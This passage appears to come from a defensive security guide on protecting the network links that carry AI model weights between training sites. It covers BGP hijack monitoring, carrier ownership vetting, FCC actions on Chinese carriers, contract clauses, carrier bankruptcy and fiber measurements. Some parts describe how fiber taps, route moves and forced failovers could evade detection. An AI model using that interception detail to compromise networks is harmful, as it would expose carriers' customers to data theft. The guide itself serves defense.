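2. **Choose providers that validate.** A provider should reject invalid routes from customers, peers and its own upstream providers, and check the first AS in each path. It should also accept from each customer only the addresses which that customer may announce. If both ends of link C buy from the same carrier, the customer can ask it to refuse routes to the encryptors' addresses from anyone else. That keeps false routes out of the only network the packets need to cross.

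3. **Publish an ASPA list.** It costs very little, even though few networks check it yet. It must include every upstream provider, including any that the customer uses only for backup, because networks that do check may reject routes through one that is missing. A customer on someone else's addresses can't publish the list for that company's network, and should find out whether the company has.

4. **Run a private certificate authority.** Staff can create the few certificates it issues on a computer that never connects to the Internet. The encryptors should trust that authority and no other. They should also find each other by numeric address instead of by name. In 2018, attackers hijacked Amazon's name service and sent visitors of a cryptocurrency website to a copy of it, a case that Kentik uses to explain hijacking. For software, the site should check every package against a signing key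 that it already holds.

5. **Buy from several upstream providers.** This helps when one provider fails or accepts a false route to a block of the same size. It helps much less against a smaller block, which can win in all of the providers' networks at once. A second pair of encryptors on addresses from an unrelated block is better protection, since the attacker would have to hijack both. Several providers also help with faults that signed records can't prevent. In May 2025, a malformed announcement made some manufacturers' routers drop their connections to neighboring networks, and Servillo and colleagues count more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds.

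6. **Monitor routes from outside.** The customer should get an alert whenever someone announces a new block inside its own or a new network appears next to it in the path. Madory thinks the second kind of alert could have exposed the Hetzner hijack, because nearly all the observation points suddenly reached the /24 through one little-known hosting company. The system needs many observation points, as over 40% of the hidden incidents that Chen and colleagues found were visible from only one. It should also run traceroutes to the encryptors from several networks, since routing tables can look normal during a hijack. Whoever runs the monitoring needs an up-to-date list of the customer's legitimate announcements. Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues, in *ARTEMIS*, argue for detection by the address owner itself, because outside services raise more false alarms and someone has to verify them, which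 can take days. A clever attacker may also plant misleading routes in the public data that detection systems learn from, according to Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?*.

7. **Stop when authentication fails.** The encryptors should block all traffic until they can establish a proper session, and nobody should be able to override this from the training software. The temptation will be strong, because a rented cluster costs money while it waits and a failed login looks like an expired certificate. Staff should therefore check the routes from outside before they replace a certificate or a key, and should never send the new one over the affected connection. The training job needs a recent checkpoint at each end so that it can pause without losing much work. After a hijack ends, the address holder should keep announcing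 the /24, since the attacker in August 2026 came back less than six hours after Hetzner withdrew its own.

A customer that can't get the address holder to sign exact records or respond at night can still safely send properly encrypted data over link C, but it should expect outages it can't end. Bringing its own addresses to the cluster would let it end them, if the cluster's owner agrees to announce those addresses. Otherwise, a private connection into the provider's network takes the tunnel off the public Internet, though the site's software downloads will usually still travel over the public Internet.

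## Writing the contract and checking that the carrier keeps it

A private connection replaces a string of unknown networks with one company that the customer can hold to a contract. The contract can give the customer the right to know who has access and what has changed, and to end the contract if the answers are unacceptable, but it won't stop a bribed technician or an intruder with a stolen password. The customer also needs its own measurements, because a carrier could break most of these terms without causing a fault.

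### Finding out who the carrier is

The customer should ask who owns the carrier before discussing terms. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a company applying to carry international traffic must name everyone who directly or indirectly holds 10% or more of it, give their citizenship and main business, and supply an ownership diagram. If a foreign investor holds 10% or more, the FCC has normally asked for the views of the Team Telecom agencies, which also review undersea cables.

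A carrier that works only inside the United States may never have been through such a review, because the FCC has authorized domestic carriers automatically since 1999. In 2026 the FCC adopted a rule requiring license holders to declare whether a "foreign adversary" such as China controls them. It will publish the declarations, so customers can check them. A company that only leases out fiber strands may not hold a license that the rule covers. If so, the customer should ask for the same declaration in the contract.

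The FCC's definition of control is useful wording for that clause. It covers the power to decide important matters through shares, board seats, a special share or an informal arrangement, so an owner with that power is covered even with a stake of only 9%.

Foreign ownership alone is a poor reason to reject a carrier. The risk depends on whether the owner, or its government, could get someone access to the network. For example, a customer might reasonably accept Zayo, which the Swedish investment firm EQT and one other buyer acquired in 2020, but refuse a Chinese state-owned carrier.

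The customer also needs a list of who made the amplifiers, switching nodes and routers, and who can log in to support them. The FCC's Covered List includes equipment and services that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, including those of Huawei and ZTE. The FCC widened its import ban on Chinese networking equipment in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026). An import ban doesn't remove equipment a carrier has already installed, so the customer should ask about that too. It should also ask how quickly the carrier installs security updates, since the Salt Typhoon intruders got in through publicly known flaws.

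The carrier should name its subcontractors and the companies whose cable or huts it uses. If it can't name them, it probably can't enforce any security terms on them.

### Security agreements as a model

When Team Telecom is willing to accept a foreign-owned carrier or undersea cable, it often asks for a security agreement as a condition of the license. The FCC files make many of these agreements public. They vary, but a typical one requires the company to:

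- name a security officer whom the agencies can reach;
- get approval before it changes equipment suppliers or hands network management to another company;
- screen the people who can reach important equipment, and log their access;
- keep certain control centers and records in the United States;
- report intrusions and changes of ownership;
- let officials inspect its sites and records.

A laboratory wants nearly all of this for itself, and a carrier that already does it for the government has less reason to call it impractical. But the laboratory has less power to enforce it, because a customer can usually only leave the carrier. The FCC could go further, and in its 2021 *Order on Revocation and Termination* it revoked China Telecom Americas' authority, partly because the company had broken the conditions attached to it.

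In the same case, the FCC concluded that no conditions would adequately reduce the risk from a carrier that the Chinese government could direct. A customer who reaches that conclusion about a carrier's owner should choose another carrier instead of adding contract terms.

Some agreements also protect the government's own access. In 2003 Global Crossing, a carrier whose US network is now part of Lumen, agreed to run a control center in the US that officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice. US citizens screened by the government were to handle surveillance requests, and often couldn't tell the company's executives about them. Applicants for international authority must also promise to comply with laws on assisting law enforcement. A security agreement is therefore good evidence that a carrier restricts access by outsiders, but the carrier may also be better prepared to intercept traffic.

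### The proposal to cut off listed Chinese carriers

The licensing rules don't generally cover Internet services or data centers, which is partly why China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile have been able to stay in US networks without licenses. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports that China Telecom Americas still connects more than 30 US Internet providers to China and nearby countries.

On April 30, 2026, the FCC (2026) voted unanimously to begin a proceeding whose main proposal would end automatic authorization for companies on the Covered List. The FCC also asked whether to forbid US carriers from interconnecting (joining networks to exchange traffic) with those companies. That ban could extend to the companies' data centers and points of presence, where a carrier connects to other networks. The agency also asked whether to forbid almost any dealings with the companies that had lost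 or been refused international authority on security grounds.

The FCC relies on its earlier findings that these carriers could copy or misroute US traffic, and that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of it, often for months. The think tank FDD (2026) told the FCC that the old licenses had given Chinese state firms direct access to the core of US networks.

US trade groups mostly accepted the main proposal but opposed a broad interconnection ban. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents smaller carriers and AI infrastructure companies, argued that people would still want to communicate with China, so a broad ban would move the traffic to exchange points in cities such as London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Tokyo. It said the rerouted traffic would cost more, take longer and be harder for US authorities to monitor. INCOMPAS asked for a ban that covers only direct contracts between carriers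 and protects a carrier whose traffic reaches a listed company through other carriers.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, warned that a ban on indirect connections could cut the United States off from parts of the world. The rural carriers' group NTCA (2026) wanted any ban limited to companies named on the list, because carriers can't easily discover who secretly controls a business partner. China Unicom's US subsidiary objected that the ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

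INCOMPAS is probably right that traffic to China would continue, though it gives no figures for how much would move. The objection is much weaker for a link between two US sites, because its traffic should rarely need to cross a Chinese carrier's network. A customer with such a link would benefit from having the equipment removed from shared US buildings, even if all traffic to China went through another country instead.

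The ban was still under consideration at the end of October (The Straits Times, *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*, 2026). On November 19 the FCC approved a different measure, which cuts the three carriers' direct access to US phone numbers (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026). The main items for its December vote concern satellites, spectrum and broadcasting (Neenan, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*, 2026).

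Even if the FCC adopts a ban, it may not apply to link C. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) notes that the proposal centers on traditional agreements between phone carriers and doesn't specify whether it covers Internet traffic exchange. The customer can get some of the same protection now by having its carrier promise not to hand its traffic to a listed company or run its circuit through a listed company's building. On IP transit, the carrier can make that promise only for its own connections.

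### The clauses to ask for

Commercial telecommunications services can add risk whatever the contract promises, according to the NIST text in Thiergart and colleagues. The most useful clauses therefore let the customer find out when something has changed.

The contract should include the route files for the working and protection paths and require the carrier to get the customer's written consent before any planned move. Emergency moves should be exempt so that repairs aren't delayed. After an emergency move, the carrier should report it within a day, supply the new route file, and either move the circuit back or let the customer end the contract. If a wavelength can reroute automatically, the contract should at least list the countries and buildings it may use.

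The customer should ask the carrier to escort every visitor to the huts, log every entry, and send a copy of the log each month. The log should cover the carrier's own staff, who have the most opportunity to misuse their access. Thiergart and colleagues allow unescorted access to rooms with readable data only to people at the highest of five vetting levels, who must still work in pairs. That level of vetting would be excessive for a hut that handles only ciphertext, but working in pairs is a cheap way to make bribery harder. The contract should also set a minimum background check for anyone who can open a splice or log in to the customer's circuit, and limit how many people can do so.

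The contract should require the carrier to notify the customer when it suspects an intrusion, because confirmation can take months. This should apply to the systems that hold route records and passwords as well as the equipment that carries the traffic. Notice within 72 hours would come too late to stop a theft that takes ten seconds, but the customer could still change keys, look for related activity and ask the carrier to preserve its logs. A year would be a sensible minimum for keeping logs, whereas Vodafone's Greek switches kept theirs for five days.

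The contract should also require the carrier to tell the customer about any legal order for the customer's traffic or records. If the law forbids this, the carrier should tell the customer as soon as the ban expires. This clause helps mainly with ordinary demands for records. Wiretap and intelligence orders usually come with a secrecy requirement, so the carrier's silence isn't evidence that there is no order.

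All these duties must also bind subcontractors and their own suppliers, as Thiergart and colleagues require. The customer should be able to leave without penalty if the carrier's ownership changes. On a prepaid IRU, that right is worth little without a refund, so a customer who leaves a 20-year IRU after five years should get back about three-quarters of the payment.

Carriers will refuse some of these terms, as the Level 3 and FiberLight contracts show. The table is a rough guide based on contracts like these and on how each service works. A hyperscaler spending a billion dollars can expect more concessions than a laboratory ordering four wavelengths.

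| Clause | Dark fiber | Wavelength | IP transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route, no move without consent | Often possible, except for emergencies and forced relocation | Sometimes, at extra cost | Refused |
| Copies of hut entry logs | Negotiable | Usually refused, because many customers share the hut | Refused |
| Vetting to the customer's standard | Usually refused; the carrier offers its own | The same | Refused |
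| Notice of suspected intrusions | Resisted; carriers prefer to report confirmed ones | The same | The same |
| Notice of legal orders where lawful | Usually possible | Usually possible | Possible for the first network only |
| Approval of each subcontractor | Resisted, especially for repairs | Refused | Refused |
| Exit if the carrier changes hands | Resisted on a prepaid IRU | Possible, or unnecessary with a short contract | The same |

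The usual remedy for a broken promise is a credit against the monthly bill. On a $6,000 wavelength, a credit won't persuade a carrier to change how it works. The right to end the contract early matters more. So does an agreed right to inspect records, because the customer has to discover a breach before it can act.

### If the carrier becomes insolvent

An IRU can last 20 years, and the carrier may fail before it ends. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest carriers of their time, both went bankrupt in 2002.

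US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt carrier to reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. The effect on an IRU depends partly on how a court classifies it. If it counts as a lease of real property, the customer can normally keep the strands for the rest of the term. If it is an ordinary contract, rejection counts as a breach, and the customer may have to claim damages alongside the carrier's other unsecured creditors. The Supreme Court ruled in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejection doesn't cancel rights a company has already granted. The case concerned trademarks, but the reasoning should also help an IRU holder.

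Even if the customer keeps its strands, a carrier that has rejected the contract in bankruptcy no longer has to repair the cable or power the huts. A tenant can usually deduct the resulting losses from its rent, but a customer that prepaid the whole IRU has no rent to deduct them from. The court may also let the carrier sell the cable free of other people's claims, so the customer has to watch for the sale and ask the court to protect its rights.

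The customer should prepare for a carrier's bankruptcy before signing. The contract can describe the IRU as a property interest, and the customer can record it in land registries where local law allows. The carrier's lenders can agree in writing to respect the IRU if they take over the cable. The customer should pay for maintenance over the term of the contract rather than up front, and have the right to hire another company if the carrier stops doing it. If the carrier gets some of the strands from another owner, the customer also needs the right to pay that owner directly, because the first company to go bankrupt may be one the customer has never dealt with.

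A customer renting a wavelength month by month risks losing much less. It could be without a link for about as long as a replacement takes to deliver, which Cogent puts at 30 days.

### Measuring the link when it is new

The customer can judge later changes only if it has good measurements from the day it accepted the link. It should record three things:

- **Delay.** The shortest of many round-trip times, with signed replies from a device at the far site, for each path and after any automatic switch.
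- **Optical loss.** How much light each section loses between one hut and the next.
- **A reflection trace.** The result of the technicians' usual light-pulse test, a graph that shows the position and loss of each splice and connector.

On dark fiber, the customer can make all three measurements itself. The traces stop at amplifiers, so somebody has to visit every hut. If link A has 12 huts, it has 13 sections, and testing two strands in each section from both ends at two wavelengths takes 104 traces. The work is tedious, but the crew has to visit the huts anyway to install the amplifiers.

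Testing at two wavelengths helps to identify clip-on couplers, which bend the fiber. A bend loses noticeably more light at 1,625 nanometers than at 1,550, while a good splice loses about the same at both. Someone should inspect any point where the loss grows with wavelength, although the cause may be only a badly coiled cable in a manhole.

With a carrier wavelength, the customer can measure delay and record errors and interruptions at its own ports, but it has to rely on the carrier for the loss figures and traces. IP transit has no fixed fiber to test, so the customer can only measure delay, run traceroutes and use the route monitoring that also guards against hijacks.

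### What to check after maintenance

Every repair and planned maintenance window gives someone a legitimate reason to open the cable, so the customer should repeat the measurements before returning traffic to the link and compare the new trace with the carrier's account of the work. Suppose a crew replaces a damaged length of cable and the section's loss rises from 20.0 to 20.4 decibels. Two new splices could easily account for that. But if the trace shows one of the new losses 12 km from the repair, the customer should ask the carrier to explain it.

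Small changes in loss are harder to judge. A tap that diverts 1% of the light adds only 0.04 decibels, which may be no more than the difference between two tests of an untouched fiber. A clean trace therefore makes a careless tap less likely, but a careful one could still go undetected.

Delay is better at revealing a changed route. Suppose link A's round trip was 13.0 milliseconds at acceptance and is 13.4 after a night of maintenance. At 102 km per millisecond of round-trip time, the extra 0.4 milliseconds means about 41 km of added fiber in each direction if both moved, or about 82 km in one direction if only one did. Temperature can't be the cause, because a 30-degree swing along the whole route would change the round trip by only about 3 microseconds. An ordinary repair can't be the cause either, because 100 meters of new cable adds about 1 microsecond.

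| Explanation | Innocent or hostile | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier moved the circuit to another cable | Usually innocent | Ask for the new route file and compare its length |
| The circuit is still on its protection path | Innocent | Have the carrier switch it back and measure again |
| The carrier added a regeneration point or changed equipment settings | Usually innocent, but a regeneration point is a new place to copy data | Ask for the equipment list and the delay of each device |
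| The far test device is busy or has moved | Innocent | Repeat the test from a second device |
| Someone moved the circuit through a building where they have a receiver | Hostile | Compare the change order with the route, and inspect the building |
| Someone inserted a device that receives the signal and sends it on | Hostile | Look for an unexplained interruption, then test each section |

The first and fifth explanations can look the same from either end of the link. A dishonest employee would probably record the move as routine work, so the customer should ask who requested it, who approved it and whether other circuits moved at the same time.

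Between maintenance windows, the customer's equipment should record received power, errors and every loss of signal. Inserting a splitter normally breaks the connection for at least a few seconds, so the customer can compare interruptions with the hut entry log and the carrier's work orders. If a hut door opened at 3 a.m. with no work order, just before a ten-second interruption, someone should inspect the hut even if the link has worked perfectly since.

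An unexplained change needn't stop a training run if the customer's own encryption is sound. The customer should keep the evidence, press the carrier to explain the change within a fixed time, and move the traffic to an equally good path if the customer has one.

### Buying the backup path separately

When a dark fiber link fails over to IP transit, it is as exposed as IP transit until it switches back. A 20 Gb/s backup can carry 108 copies of a 2 TB model in a day, so one day a year on the backup is enough to expose everything the customer paid to protect. An adversary who knows how the failover works can choose when it happens by cutting the cable.

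The customer should therefore buy the backup as if it were the main link, with its own ownership check, route files, contract terms and acceptance tests. It should compare the two sets of route files for shared buildings, bridges and conduit, because two sellers may be leasing strands in the same cable. Routes that were separate at signing can also come to overlap when one seller moves its circuit, so both contracts need the clause on moves.

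A good backup can be cheap compared with stopping training. If 50,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, an idle hour costs $100,000. Four 400 Gb/s wavelengths for link A would cost $24,000 to $54,400 a month at the prices used earlier, so a second optical path would pay for itself by preventing 15 to 33 minutes of idle time a month. The case for a second path is weaker if each site can train alone for a while.

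The customer should also send real traffic over the backup every few months to check that it still works, and repeat the measurements then. Otherwise the customer may not discover an expired certificate until an outage.

### When to fail over and when to pause

The customer should decide before an outage whether its traffic may use the backup, because the staff on duty will be under pressure to get the run going again. If the customer wouldn't let the same traffic use the backup permanently, it shouldn't allow that during an outage, even for an hour.

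| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The backup is an optical path that passed the same checks | Fail over automatically |
| The backup is IP transit, with the customer's own encryptors and post-quantum key exchange | Fail over if the customer accepts that others may record the ciphertext; reduce the traffic to what fits |
| The backup relies on the carrier's encryption or an older key exchange | Keep weights, gradients, code and passwords off it; pause, or let each site train alone |
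| The backup enters a country that the customer has ruled out | Pause |
| The encryptors can't authenticate each other | Pause, whichever path is in use |
| The main link fails repeatedly without a convincing explanation | Stop automatic failover and have someone decide each time |

For a customer in the second row, speed may be a bigger problem than secrecy. Link A has 80 times the capacity of a 20 Gb/s backup, so ordinary synchronized training would be very slow over the backup. It would be better to use the backup for scheduler commands and status readings while each site works from its own recent checkpoint.

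An automatic failover should alert a named person and expire after a set time, perhaps an hour, unless that person extends it. Otherwise a link can stay on its backup for weeks because nothing appears to be wrong. A person should also decide when to return to the main link. Someone may have cut the cable to get a repair crew to open it, so the customer should finish the tests before using it again.
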